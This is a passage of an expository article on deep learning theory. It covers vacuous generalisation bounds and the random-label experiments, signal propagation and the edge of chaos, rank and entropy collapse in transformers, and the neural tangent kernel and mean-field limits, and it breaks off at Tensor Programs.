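# The limits of deep learning theory: coarse regularities and the unexplained computation inside neural networks

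## What deep learning theory studies, and what makes a result coarse

Deep learning theory studies how artificial neural networks learn from data and why they perform as well as they do. It draws on statistics, optimisation and physics, and increasingly on controlled experiments. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers from examples, so no programmer writes the method the finished network uses. Theorists have found accurate laws for several overall properties of networks, such as how fast errors fall as the training data grow. Because the same laws hold for networks that do quite different jobs, they do not explain what any particular network computes or how.

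### Networks, training and transformers

A network receives a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector h by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies a simple nonlinear function φ to every entry, so the next layer receives φ(Wh + b). A common φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero. The entries of W and b are the network's parameters, which researchers loosely call its weights. A layer's outputs are its activations, one per neuron. Activations vary with the input even after training ends and the weights are fixed. Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers.

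Training adjusts the weights, together written θ, to reduce a loss L(θ), which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples. Gradient descent computes the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a small step in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), and repeats. The learning rate η sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. The weights start out random, usually drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, because neurons that started identical would receive identical updates and stay identical. Two runs that start from different random draws end with different weights, and often with almost the same loss.

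Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a researcher can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. They therefore attribute the difficulty of understanding training to its complexity.

The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. Each position in the text then has one running vector, called the residual stream, which every block of the transformer updates. Each block contains several attention heads and a small feed-forward network. An attention head compares the current position with itself and earlier positions, weights each by how well it matches, and adds a mixture of their information to the current vector. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time and adds its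 own result. After any block, the vector at a position is therefore its starting value plus the sum of all the updates so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) derives from this sum that the residual stream is the only channel through which the components communicate across layers and positions. At the end, an unembedding layer turns the final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025).

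### Generalisation bounds

The earliest theorists asked which functions a simple model can represent. Later theorists asked when a model that fits its training examples will also generalise, meaning that it does well on new examples.

The classical mathematics assumes that training examples and new examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The training error is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong. The true error is its probability of getting a new example wrong, and the difference between the two is the generalisation gap. A generalisation bound is a theorem that sets an upper limit on this gap. Classical bounds hold for every function in a model class at once, a property called uniform convergence. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that a class has this property exactly when its capacity, meaning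 its flexibility in fitting data, is finite. The best-known measure of capacity for yes/no classification is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis or VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3, because lines can produce all eight labellings of a triangle's corners, but any four points have some labelling that no line can produce.

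For a class with VC dimension d and n training examples, the upper bound on the gap is roughly √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes explicit that the bound is informative only when d is smaller than n. Modern networks are far from meeting this condition, because their VC dimension is typically at least as large as their number of weights. For a network with 45 million weights and 60,000 images of handwritten digits, *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calculates a bound of about 30 on a gap that cannot exceed 1. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) reports that, on the same kind of digits, a first layer of just 72 neurons is enough to make bounds of this type vacuous.

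It seemed plausible that SGD could reach only a small, simple subset of the enormous number of functions a network can represent. If so, theorists could use the capacity of that subset in the bound and keep the classical explanation.

### The random-label experiments

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that idea by training networks on random labels, which left no relationship between image and label to learn. They gave a random label to every training image in two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 held-out images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They used the same networks, optimiser and settings as for the true labels. The accuracies below come from runs without explicit regularisation,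 which covers techniques engineers use against overfitting, such as penalties on large weights.

| Data and network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | true | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | random | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| CIFAR-10, small AlexNet | true | 100.0% | 76.07% |
| CIFAR-10, small AlexNet | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
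| ImageNet, Inception V3 | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The networks trained on random labels did no better on new images than guessing, which would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. They still memorised the training set, and reaching zero training loss took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with true labels, according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay on the influence of the experiments. Even with two standard regularisers switched on, the ImageNet network matched 91.18% of its random labels. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on images of pure noise, which the networks fitted too. When they randomised only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, training accuracy stayed perfect and the test error rose steadily with the fraction, up to the 90% error rate of guessing.

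These results make several generalization bounds uninformative. Rademacher complexity, a common alternative to the VC dimension, measures how closely the best function in a class can match random plus and minus signs on the training inputs. If a class can fit random labels almost perfectly, its Rademacher complexity is close to 1, the maximum, and the bound becomes trivial. Bounds based on the VC dimension fail for the same reason. Uniform stability measures the largest change in a learning algorithm's loss when a single training example is swapped, but it depends only on the algorithm and not on the labels.

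Zhang and colleagues describe randomising the labels as "solely a data transformation". The small Inception network had the same 1,649,402 weights and the same training procedure in both CIFAR-10 runs, but its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% with random ones. A quantity that depends only on the architecture and the procedure is the same in both runs, so it cannot explain the difference. The explanation must involve the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the theorems still hold, because low capacity is a condition for a guarantee that covers every possible distribution, and a flexible class of models can still succeed on a particular one.

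### From guarantees to measurement

Theorists responded with bounds that use properties of the trained weights, which do depend on the data. Dziugaite and Roy trained one architecture, a single hidden layer of 600 neurons, on true and on random labels for a two-class version of the digits task. The best available upper estimate of its VC dimension was 26 million in both cases. They then added random noise to the trained weights and looked for the broadest noise that left the training error low. Their PAC-Bayes bound grows with the statistical distance between the distribution of these noisy weights and one that does not depend on the training labels. That distance was 5,144 for the true labels and 201,131 for the random ones. The resulting bound on the error was loose but informative for the true labels, at 0.161 against a measured test error of about 0.034. For the random labels it was 1.352,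 which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that many other data-dependent bounds can grow as the training set grows, even though more data make the networks better. They also constructed cases in which no uniform convergence bound can work. A second essay, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, describes a linear case. Each input has a few dimensions of signal and a vast number of dimensions of random noise. One step of gradient descent produces a classifier whose weights contain the signal plus a sum of the noise vectors from the training set. The noise in a new input is nearly perpendicular to that sum, so the signal determines the output and the classifier is right. If the sign of the noise in every training input is flipped, the stored noise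 points against the correct answer and outweighs the signal, so the same classifier gets every flipped example wrong. Since the flipped sample was as likely as the original, a bound that covers both must allow a gap of nearly 1 between the error on the sample and the error on new inputs.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks the crisis was overstated, because older and less famous bounds had handled flexible models all along. For an error between 0 and 1, one of them says that with probability at least 1 − δ

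true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the trained network. The size of a compressed file gives a usable upper estimate of K. A huge network can thus have a strong guarantee if it compresses well. The approach has since reached language models: Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, fine-tuned billion-parameter models through extremely compact updates and obtained guarantees within 6–11% of the measured accuracy, on mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries.

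So some generalisation bounds for large networks are now non-vacuous. Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that description length depends on the encoding, and that a model with a short description under one encoding can have a long one under another. Wilson's inequality still holds, because it applies to any encoding fixed in advance. But it does not explain why gradient descent, on natural data, finds networks that a given encoding compresses.

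Meanwhile, much of the field moved from worst-case bounds to average-case predictions. A worst-case bound has to hold for every data distribution, and an upper bound of 0.9 on the error is consistent with a measured error of 0.02. An average-case theory predicts the typical value of a quantity over random initial weights and random samples, so an experiment can contradict it by measuring a value that is too high or too low. Physicists had studied simple models this way for decades. Simon and colleagues propose calling the modern version "learning mechanics" and describe it as concerned with the course of training, falsifiable numerical predictions, and above all "coarse aggregate statistics".

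### A test for coarseness

We can call a result about neural networks a coarse regularity if two networks could match on every quantity in it and still compute different functions or use different algorithms. Such a result involves a few aggregate quantities and stays true across networks that differ in these ways.

The ideal gas law is a coarse result in this sense. It relates the pressure P and volume V of an ideal gas by PV = NkT, where N is the number of molecules, T the temperature and k a constant. Two canisters can agree on all of these even if no molecule in one has the same position as any molecule in the other. Engineers use the law to design engines, and physicists learned a good deal about matter by working out why it holds. The word "coarse" describes only how much a result leaves open, so coarse results about networks can also be exact, useful and deep. The theorem that ties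 uniform convergence to finite capacity is all three.

The VC bound is coarse by this test because it is the same for both Inception networks. They have the same capacity and were trained on the same number of examples, but one recognises frogs while the other reproduces a list of random labels. The newer bounds are also coarse, even though they depend on the data. The guarantee of Zhu and colleagues depends on the score on the training prompts, the number of prompts and of sampled answers, and the compressed size of the update. A model fine-tuned for mathematics and one fine-tuned for database queries could match on all of these and would then receive the same guarantee.

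Even if two networks match on a much longer list of statistics, that may not show that they perform the same computation. Suppose someone scrambles the pixels of every photograph in one fixed way and reorders the first-layer weights of a fully connected network to match. The new network has the same loss on the scrambled photographs as the old one has on the originals, the same activations in every layer, and the same collection of weight values. But the two networks will generally give different outputs for the same unscrambled photograph. One could fairly reply that they perform one computation on differently arranged inputs, but that reply relies on knowing what the computation is, and the matching statistics don't provide that knowledge.

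At the other extreme, a list of every weight and its position, together with the architecture, completely determines the function, but it is useless as an explanation because it only restates the network. "Structured computation" here means a level of description between the statistics and the full list. It consists of the intermediate variables that a trained network represents and the steps by which it combines them to reach an output. In long addition on paper, the intermediate variables are the column sums and the carries, and the steps are the rules for getting from one column to the next. Researchers have recovered such a description for a small network that adds numbers modulo 113.

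### Function, steps and origin

Explaining a network can mean answering any of three questions. One is what function the network computes, meaning which output goes with each input. Anyone with the weights can answer this for a single input by running the network, though a compact statement that covers all inputs may be hard to find.

Another question is what steps the network uses to compute that function. Its outputs are not enough to answer this, because different procedures can compute the same function. For example, a program can add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time or evaluate n(n + 1)/2, and the result is the same for every n. The random-label network on CIFAR-10 is known to return the label the experimenters assigned to each of 50,000 images, but we cannot tell from its accuracies how it stores those labels or retrieves the right one.

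The remaining question is why training found those steps when other settings of the same weights would have fitted the data equally well. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that philosophers draw a related distinction between opacity about what a trained model has learned and opacity about how it learned it, and they place the puzzle of generalisation closer to the latter. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the other. A researcher might decode every step of a finished network and still not know why gradient descent settled there. Zhang and colleagues showed that gradient descent on a linear model, started from zero, finds the solution with the smallest weights among all those that fit the data, but this result explains very little about what a deep network does with a photograph of a frog.

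## Signal propagation through random networks

Before training, a network's weights are random, so it computes a random function. Gradient descent can improve that function only if information about the input reaches the last layer and information about the error reaches the first. Signal propagation theory describes how the size and similarity of activations change from layer to layer, and how gradients change as they pass backward through the network. In wide networks these quantities follow short recursions, which theorists derived for simple networks in 2016 and have since extended to transformers.

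### The size of a signal

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied fully connected networks with random weights. For layers of N neurons, the weights and biases are drawn from normal distributions with mean zero and variances σw²/N and σb², respectively. Let zⱼ be the pre-activation of neuron j, meaning its total input before the nonlinear function φ is applied. Neuron i in the next layer has pre-activation Σⱼ Wᵢⱼφ(zⱼ) + bᵢ.

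The size of the signal in a layer is q, the mean square of its pre-activations. To find q in the next layer, hold the current layer fixed and average the square of Σⱼ Wᵢⱼφ(zⱼ) + bᵢ over the random weights and biases. Products of two different weights average to zero, because the weights are independent and have mean zero. Each squared weight contributes σw²/N times φ(zⱼ)², and the bias contributes σb². The total is

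σw² · (1/N) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ)² + σb².

Dividing the weight variance by N keeps this sum from growing with the width.

The formula still contains the individual neurons of the current layer. In a wide layer, however, the pre-activations closely follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance q, since each is a sum of many independent random terms. The average over neurons is then close to its expected value, which gives the recursion

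qₗ₊₁ = σw² E[φ(√qₗ g)²] + σb².

Here l is the layer number, g is a standard normal variable, and E is the average over g. Thus one number per layer is enough to describe the size of the signal in a network with millions of weights.

For φ = tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1, q converges to a fixed value q* that does not depend on the size of the input. Poole and colleagues found that convergence often takes only four layers, and that individual simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer closely matched the prediction. If the biases are zero and σw² is below 1, q* is zero, so the signal dies out.

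ReLU networks do not have a preferred size of this kind. Half of the pre-activations are negative and become zero, and the rest keep their squares, so E[φ(√q g)²] = q/2. With zero biases the recursion becomes

qₗ₊₁ = (σw²/2) qₗ.

At σw² = 1.5, each layer multiplies the mean square by 0.75, so 50 layers shrink it to about 6 × 10⁻⁷ of its original value. At σw² = 2.5, the factor is 1.25, and 50 layers enlarge it about 70,000-fold. Only σw² = 2 preserves the mean square. Kaiming He and colleagues had proposed this value in 2015, and it became a standard rule for initialising ReLU networks.

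### Order, chaos and the boundary

A signal of the right size is of little use if every input produces the same vector. Poole and colleagues therefore followed two inputs through the same random network and tracked the correlation c between their pre-activations, which is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. The derivation is the same as before, except that a product of the two inputs' activations replaces the square. Once both signals have reached size q*, the correlation follows

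cₗ₊₁ = (σw² E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + σb²) / q*,

where u₁ and u₂ are normal variables with mean zero, variance q* and correlation cₗ.

Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 is always a fixed point. The slope of the recursion at that point determines what happens to inputs that are almost identical:

χ = σw² E[φ′(√q* g)²],

where φ′ is the derivative of φ. Each layer multiplies a small difference 1 − c by χ. Equivalently, χ is the average factor by which one layer stretches or shrinks the squared distance between two nearby inputs.

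If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and inputs become more alike with every layer until images of a frog and a truck produce almost the same vector. If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase. Two nearly identical photographs of a frog become less correlated with depth, and their correlation settles at a lower value that doesn't depend on how similar the inputs were. In both phases, a deep enough network loses information about which inputs resembled each other. The boundary, χ = 1, is a curve in the plane of σw² and σb² that theorists call the edge of chaos. For tanh, the curve starts at σw² = 1 when σb² = 0, and σw² increases along it as σb² increases.

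Random networks in the chaotic phase compute intricate functions. Poole and colleagues fed such networks inputs lying on a circle and found that the length of the resulting curve grew exponentially with depth. In a tanh network with a single hidden layer of N neurons, the corresponding curve, suitably normalised, cannot be longer than 2√N. Even untrained deep networks can therefore compute functions that a shallow network cannot efficiently reproduce.

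Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned the slope into a limit on depth. In the ordered phase, 1 − c shrinks in proportion to χˡ, which equals e^(−l/ξ) with

ξ = −1/ln χ.

The depth scale ξ is the number of layers over which the difference falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. It is 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and 49.5 layers for χ = 0.98, and it becomes infinite at the boundary. The chaotic phase also has a finite depth scale, which depends on the slope of the recursion at the lower correlation.

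During backpropagation, each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by the same χ, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Schoenholz and colleagues measured gradients in random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons and found good agreement with this prediction, except close to the boundary between the phases, where the limited width affected the results.

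Schoenholz and colleagues then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers, with σw² between 1 and 4, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Training worked up to a depth of roughly 6ξ, or about 57 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 300 for χ = 0.98. This limit did not obviously depend on the dataset, the optimiser or the length of training. They observed the factor of six but did not derive it. The theory also correctly predicted the effect of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off activations during training. Dropout makes even two copies of the same input diverge, so the boundary disappears, and very light dropout limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

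ReLU fell outside their analysis because q need not settle, but the zero-bias case is easy to work out. The derivative φ′ is 0 for half the neurons and 1 for the other half, so small distances and squared gradients grow by χ = σw²/2 per layer, the same factor as the signal. At σw² = 2, all three keep their average size. The correlation behaves differently, because σw² cancels out of its recursion:

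cₗ₊₁ = (1/π)(√(1 − cₗ²) + cₗ(π − arccos cₗ)).

In a random ReLU network, two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and about 0.99 after 50, whatever the weight variance. The standard ReLU rule keeps gradients stable, but distinct inputs still become more alike with depth.

### Finite width and the choice of a starting point

Real layers have a limited number of neurons, so an average over a layer fluctuates around its expected value. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that 50 neurons per layer are enough for behaviour close to the infinite-width limit. However, small deviations accumulate over many layers.

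*Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) illustrates this with a layer that multiplies the squared distance between two inputs by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The mean squared distance over many networks stays constant because the distance grows in a few of them. In a typical network, the squared distance shrinks by 1% every two layers, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Someone who trains a single network will usually get a typical one. Caesar calculates that a tanh network with a bias variance of 0.05 needs a σw² about 8/N above the infinite-width boundary to preserve the typical distance. The calculation also explains why simulations had found a shift and some theoretical expansions had not. The simulations followed single networks, and the expansions averaged over many.

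The ReLU rule has the same weakness. At σw² = 2 the mean signal stays constant, but the typical mean square shrinks by a factor of about e^(−5/(2N)) per layer. After 50 layers, about 14% of it remains in a network with 64 neurons per layer, compared with about 89% in one with 1,024.

*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues, 2025) points out that networks on most of the boundary still train poorly, except where the bias variance is very small. One reason is that χ = 1 preserves only tiny differences between inputs. The curvature of φ still pushes inputs together when they differ more, and 1 − c falls roughly as 1/l. The effect is weaker when the signal is small, because tanh is then almost linear, but a network with only linear activations can represent only linear functions. An engineer choosing a point on the boundary must therefore trade nonlinearity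 against signal propagation.

Caesar tested such a choice in tanh networks with 96 layers of 64 neurons, training 100 networks per rule on MNIST. A common rule, σw² = 1 with zero biases, gave a mean accuracy of 71.3%. A better point on the infinite-width boundary, together with a first layer scaled to match it, gave 89.3%. The finite-width correction raised this to 90.3%, a difference within the statistical error, so most of the benefit came from the choice of point and the first layer. These networks had no normalisation layers or skip connections, which engineers usually use to keep deep networks trainable.

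### Rank collapse and entropy collapse in transformers

In a transformer, the theory compares the tokens of one text instead of two separate inputs. If the tokens' vectors converge, later layers receive the same information at every position. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) calculates when this happens in a random transformer, and when attention fails in the opposite way.

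An attention layer computes a query vector and a key vector for each token by multiplying the token's vector by two weight matrices. The score between tokens t and s is the dot product of t's query and s's key, divided by √d, where d is the length of the vectors. A softmax turns the T scores for token t into positive weights that add up to 1:

Aₜₛ = e^(aₜₛ) / Σᵣ e^(aₜᵣ).

The layer's output at position t is the average of all the tokens' value vectors with these weights. A third matrix produces the value vectors.

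If the query and key matrices start very small, every score is near zero and every attention weight is near 1/T for a sequence of T tokens. Each position then receives the same average, and the tokens' vectors become identical. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank one. If the matrices start very large, a few tokens receive nearly all the weight. The random initial matrices determine which tokens those are, so the pattern doesn't reflect the meaning of the text, and training becomes unstable. This is called entropy collapse, because the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread, falls towards zero.

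Giorlandino and Goldt find the transition through a parallel with the random energy model, which the physicist Bernard Derrida analysed in 1981. A system in this model has an enormous number of possible states, each with a random energy drawn from a normal distribution. The probability of a state with energy E is e^(−βE) divided by the sum of such terms over all states, where β is the inverse of the temperature. Each row of an attention matrix has the same form, with tokens in place of states and scores in place of energies. In Derrida's model the variance of the energies grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of states, so Giorlandino and Goldt set the variance of the scores to β² ln T, where T is the number of tokens and β now measures the scale of the initial query and key weights.

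The threshold is easy to derive if the tokens start out as perpendicular vectors of standard length. About T·e^(−k²/2) of the scores lie near k standard deviations above zero, and each adds e^(kβ√(ln T)) to the softmax sum. Their total contribution is largest at k = β√(ln T), but the highest of T random scores is only about √(2 ln T) standard deviations above zero. When β is below √2, the scores that contribute most lie below this maximum and belong to many tokens, so attention stays spread out. When β is above √2, no scores exist at the k where the contribution would peak, and the few highest scores dominate the sum.

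For tokens in general, the critical scale is

βc = √(2 / (q(q − p))),

where q is the mean squared length of the token vectors, divided by d, and p is the mean overlap between different tokens, scaled in the same way. With q = 1 and p = 0 this gives √2, or about 1.41. If a normalisation layer keeps q at 1, the threshold rises as tokens become more alike, so the first layer sets the strictest limit.

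The sum of the squared attention weights shows how sharp the transition is. It is 1/T when attention is spread evenly over T tokens and 1 when it all goes to one token. As the text gets longer, the sum tends to zero when β is below βc and to 1 − βc/β when β is above it. At β = 1.8 in the first layer, it is about 0.21, the value for attention split equally among about five tokens, however long the text is.

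Attention alone does not work well on either side of the threshold. Below it, a single layer makes the tokens identical in the limit of long texts. A skip connection of strength α repairs this by adding α times the original vector to the layer's output. While the tokens are still nearly perpendicular, each layer then multiplies their similarity by about 1 + σv²/α², where σv² is the scale of the value weights. At σv² = 0.2, the factor is 1.2 for α = 1 and 1.05 for α = 2, so deeper models need stronger skip connections. Above the threshold, skip connections do not help, because attention remains fixed on a few arbitrary tokens.

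Giorlandino and Goldt tested these predictions by training versions of BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words. They used TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, and hid 15% of the words.

| Query/key scale β | Skip strength α | Layers | Predicted regime | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.02 | 1.5 and 2.0 | 60 | trainable | trained |
| about 0.02 | 1.0 | 60 | rank collapse | failed to train |
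| 1.8 | 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 | 12 | entropy collapse | failed to train |

The value β ≈ 0.02 comes from the default settings of the Hugging Face library, and α = 1 is the ordinary strength of a skip connection. The theory correctly predicted that this standard configuration would fail at 60 layers and that a stronger skip connection would fix it. The models with large β had only 12 layers, to rule out rank collapse as the cause of their failure. In a separate experiment with a single attention layer, a lower learning rate partly relieved entropy collapse, so a bad initialization in that regime does not always make training fail.

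The predictions are exact only for infinitely long texts, and real models begin to deviate from them at about half the critical scale. BERT lets each token attend to the whole text, but in models that read only from left to right, like most chatbots, early tokens have too little context for the theory to hold. Giorlandino and Goldt found that it still describes the last tokens of a sequence well. *Homogenized Transformers* (Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet, 2026) proves, using a different mathematical limit, that tokens can still cluster when every layer has its own independent random weights. Earlier proofs had assumed that every layer repeats the same operation.

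Below βc, the gradients of the query and key weights tend to zero as texts grow longer. This suggests that attention could never start to learn, which seems to contradict the successful runs. Giorlandino and Goldt explain that the skip connections still carry gradients to the token embeddings. The first update changes the embeddings and breaks the symmetric arrangement of tokens that the calculation relies on, so the result about vanishing gradients applies only to the initial weights.

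### The comparison with brains

Neuroscientists describe a similar balance with the branching ratio, the average number of neurons that one active neuron activates in the next time step. *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis* explains that activity dies down if the ratio is below one, grows if it is above one, and stays steady on average if it is exactly one. The critical brain hypothesis holds that brains operate near a ratio of one. The arithmetic is the same as for the ReLU signal. Over 50 steps, a ratio of 0.9 leaves about 0.5% of the activity, and a ratio of 1.1 multiplies it by about 117.

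The best-known evidence comes from John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz, who in 2003 recorded slices of rat cortex with arrays of 60 electrodes. They found bursts of activity, which they called neuronal avalanches, and a branching ratio close to one. *Critical brain networks* notes that they calculated this ratio from the number of active electrodes. The ratio is therefore indirect evidence of how many neurons one neuron triggers. Avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about 3/2, and the data suggested an exponent of 2 for durations. *Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models Explain Scaling Relations Experimentally Observed in the Brain* reports that a branching process has these exponents at its critical point.

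Neuroscientists still disagree about what such data show. *Disentangling the critical signatures of neural activity* calls the brain criticality hypothesis "still widely debated" and notes that mechanisms other than criticality can also produce power-law avalanches. Yu (2022), in *Toward a Unified Analysis of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis*, says that many findings are controversial and that there is no standard method of analysis.

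Ghavasieh and colleagues looked for avalanches in artificial networks, defining an avalanche as a run of layers in which the signal stays above its initial strength. They collected about four million from random tanh networks and found exponents of about 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration, noticeably different from those of the rat cortex. Caesar obtains almost the same values, 4/3 and 3/2, from a random walk without drift. The logarithm of the distance between two inputs follows such a walk when each layer multiplies the distance by a random factor. The power laws in these networks therefore do not require anything like one neuron setting off another. Ghavasieh and colleagues found a closer match to a branching process in ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks with skip connections.

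The two kinds of balance also concern different quantities. The brain's branching ratio is based on how many neurons fire, whereas setting σw² = 2 stabilises the strength of the activity. In a random ReLU network with zero biases, about half the neurons in each layer are active at any weight variance, because pre-activations are as likely to be positive as negative. The ratio of active neurons from one layer to the next is therefore about one even when the signal is vanishing or exploding. The comparison helps explain why a multiplier must be close to one when a signal passes through many steps, but it is weak evidence that brains and artificial networks work alike.

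### Trainability and the learned function

Signal propagation is coarse by the test in the previous section. Two wide random networks with the same depth, φ, σw² and σb² have almost the same signal sizes and correlations at every layer, yet they compute different functions even before training. The recursions do not include the task, so the theory makes the same prediction whether the network will be trained on true labels or on the random labels of Zhang and colleagues.

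This makes the theory better at explaining failure than success. Rank collapse explains why a 60-layer transformer does not train when its tokens have become identical, and it suggests a remedy. But if the model does train, the theory establishes only that a necessary condition held. Poole and colleagues describe random networks as a "null model", a baseline that can help researchers see what is special about trained networks.

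The recursions' main assumption is that weights in different layers are independent. Koubbi and colleagues note that this holds only at initialisation, because training creates correlations between the weights. Good initialisation also does not rule out problems during training. *Force without transmission* (2026) deliberately produced rank collapse while training small language models with 12 and 24 layers. A later paper by other researchers, *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), covers trained models.

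The mathematics of random networks has nevertheless been useful for studying training. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a 2026 essay, describes the work of Poole, Schoenholz and their colleagues as leading directly to maximal update parameterisation, a rule for choosing learning rates and initial weights as networks get wider. The essay calls the rule a clear practical success, but describes a theory of which features a network learns as "far from established".

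## Infinitely wide networks and hyperparameter transfer

The recursions for random networks hold only until training starts. To follow training, theorists again let the width go to infinity and found two limits, depending on how they scaled the network's output. The internal representations stay almost fixed in one limit and change in the other. Work on the second limit led to a rule for setting learning rates in large models.

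### Two ways to scale the output

Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons and a single output:

f(x) = (1/Nˢ) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x).

Neuron i has incoming weights wᵢ and an outgoing weight aᵢ. All weights start at random values whose size does not depend on N. The exponent s is either 1/2 or 1.

Suppose N is 10,000 and training has to raise the output for some input by 1. With s = 1/2, the network divides the sum of the neurons' terms by 100, so each term has to rise by 0.01 on average. With s = 1, the network divides the sum by 10,000, so each term has to rise by 1 on average.

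Gradient descent does coordinate the neurons in this way. For one training example with target y and loss ½(f(x) − y)², let r = f(x) − y be the error. One step changes the incoming weights by

Δwᵢ = −η r N⁻ˢ aᵢ φ′(wᵢ · x) x,

and to first order these changes alter the output by

Δf = −η r N⁻²ˢ Σᵢ aᵢ² φ′(wᵢ · x)² |x|².

No term in the last sum is negative, so the sum grows in proportion to N. At s = 1/2 the factor N⁻²ˢ = 1/N cancels this growth. The output changes by order one, meaning by an amount that neither vanishes nor explodes as N grows, although each weight moves only about 1/√N. The second-order terms add up to at most about 1/√N and disappear in the limit. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights θ₀:

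f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

This model is linear in the weights, though still nonlinear in x. A single function determines how it learns, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

A training step on x with error r changes the prediction for x′ by −ηrK(x, x′). For the network above, K is an average over neurons, so in a very wide network it is almost the same for every random draw of the weights and barely changes during training. For a given error, how much a step on one photograph changes the prediction for another is therefore nearly fixed before the network has seen any labels.

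At s = 1, the same learning rate would move each weight and the output by only about 1/N, so training would stall in wide networks. Multiplying the learning rate by N makes both changes of order one. The second-order terms are then also of order one, so the linear approximation fails and the kernel changes during training.

| | Divide by √N | Divide by N, learning rate × N |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | order 1 | about 1/√N |
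| Movement of each weight | about 1/√N | order 1 |
| Change in the output | order 1 | order 1 |
| Second-order terms | at most about 1/√N | order 1 |
| Kernel during training | fixed | changes |

The second column is the mean-field limit. The output is now an average over neurons, so a probability distribution over the pairs (a, w) can replace the list of neurons, and training changes this distribution deterministically. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* recounts that several groups worked this out around 2018, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

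### Lazy and rich training

Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues called training "lazy" when the weights and representations hardly move. Theorists call the opposite case "rich". Both can occur in networks of finite width. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment of Chizat's in which a network of 200 ReLU neurons learned to imitate a "teacher" network of three, on two-dimensional inputs. The runs differed only in a constant that multiplied the output. With the constant at 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions. With the constant at 30, the weights barely moved, but the loss still fell.

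The lazy limit has the more complete theory. With a squared loss and small steps, training becomes kernel regression, which statisticians already understood well, and theorists can predict the average test error from the kernel and the data. But Simon and colleagues note that these linearised models often need far more examples than real networks do. They also cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is close to linear, so the lazy limit may describe fine-tuning better than pretraining.

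### Tensor Programs and μP

Greg Yang extended the analysis to deep networks in a series of papers called Tensor Programs. They represent a network's forward and backward passes as a sequence of basic operations, and their central theorem describes the statistics of the resulting vectors as the width goes to infinity. The signal-propagation recursions are special cases. The fourth paper, by Yang and Edward Hu, covers networks that learn features.

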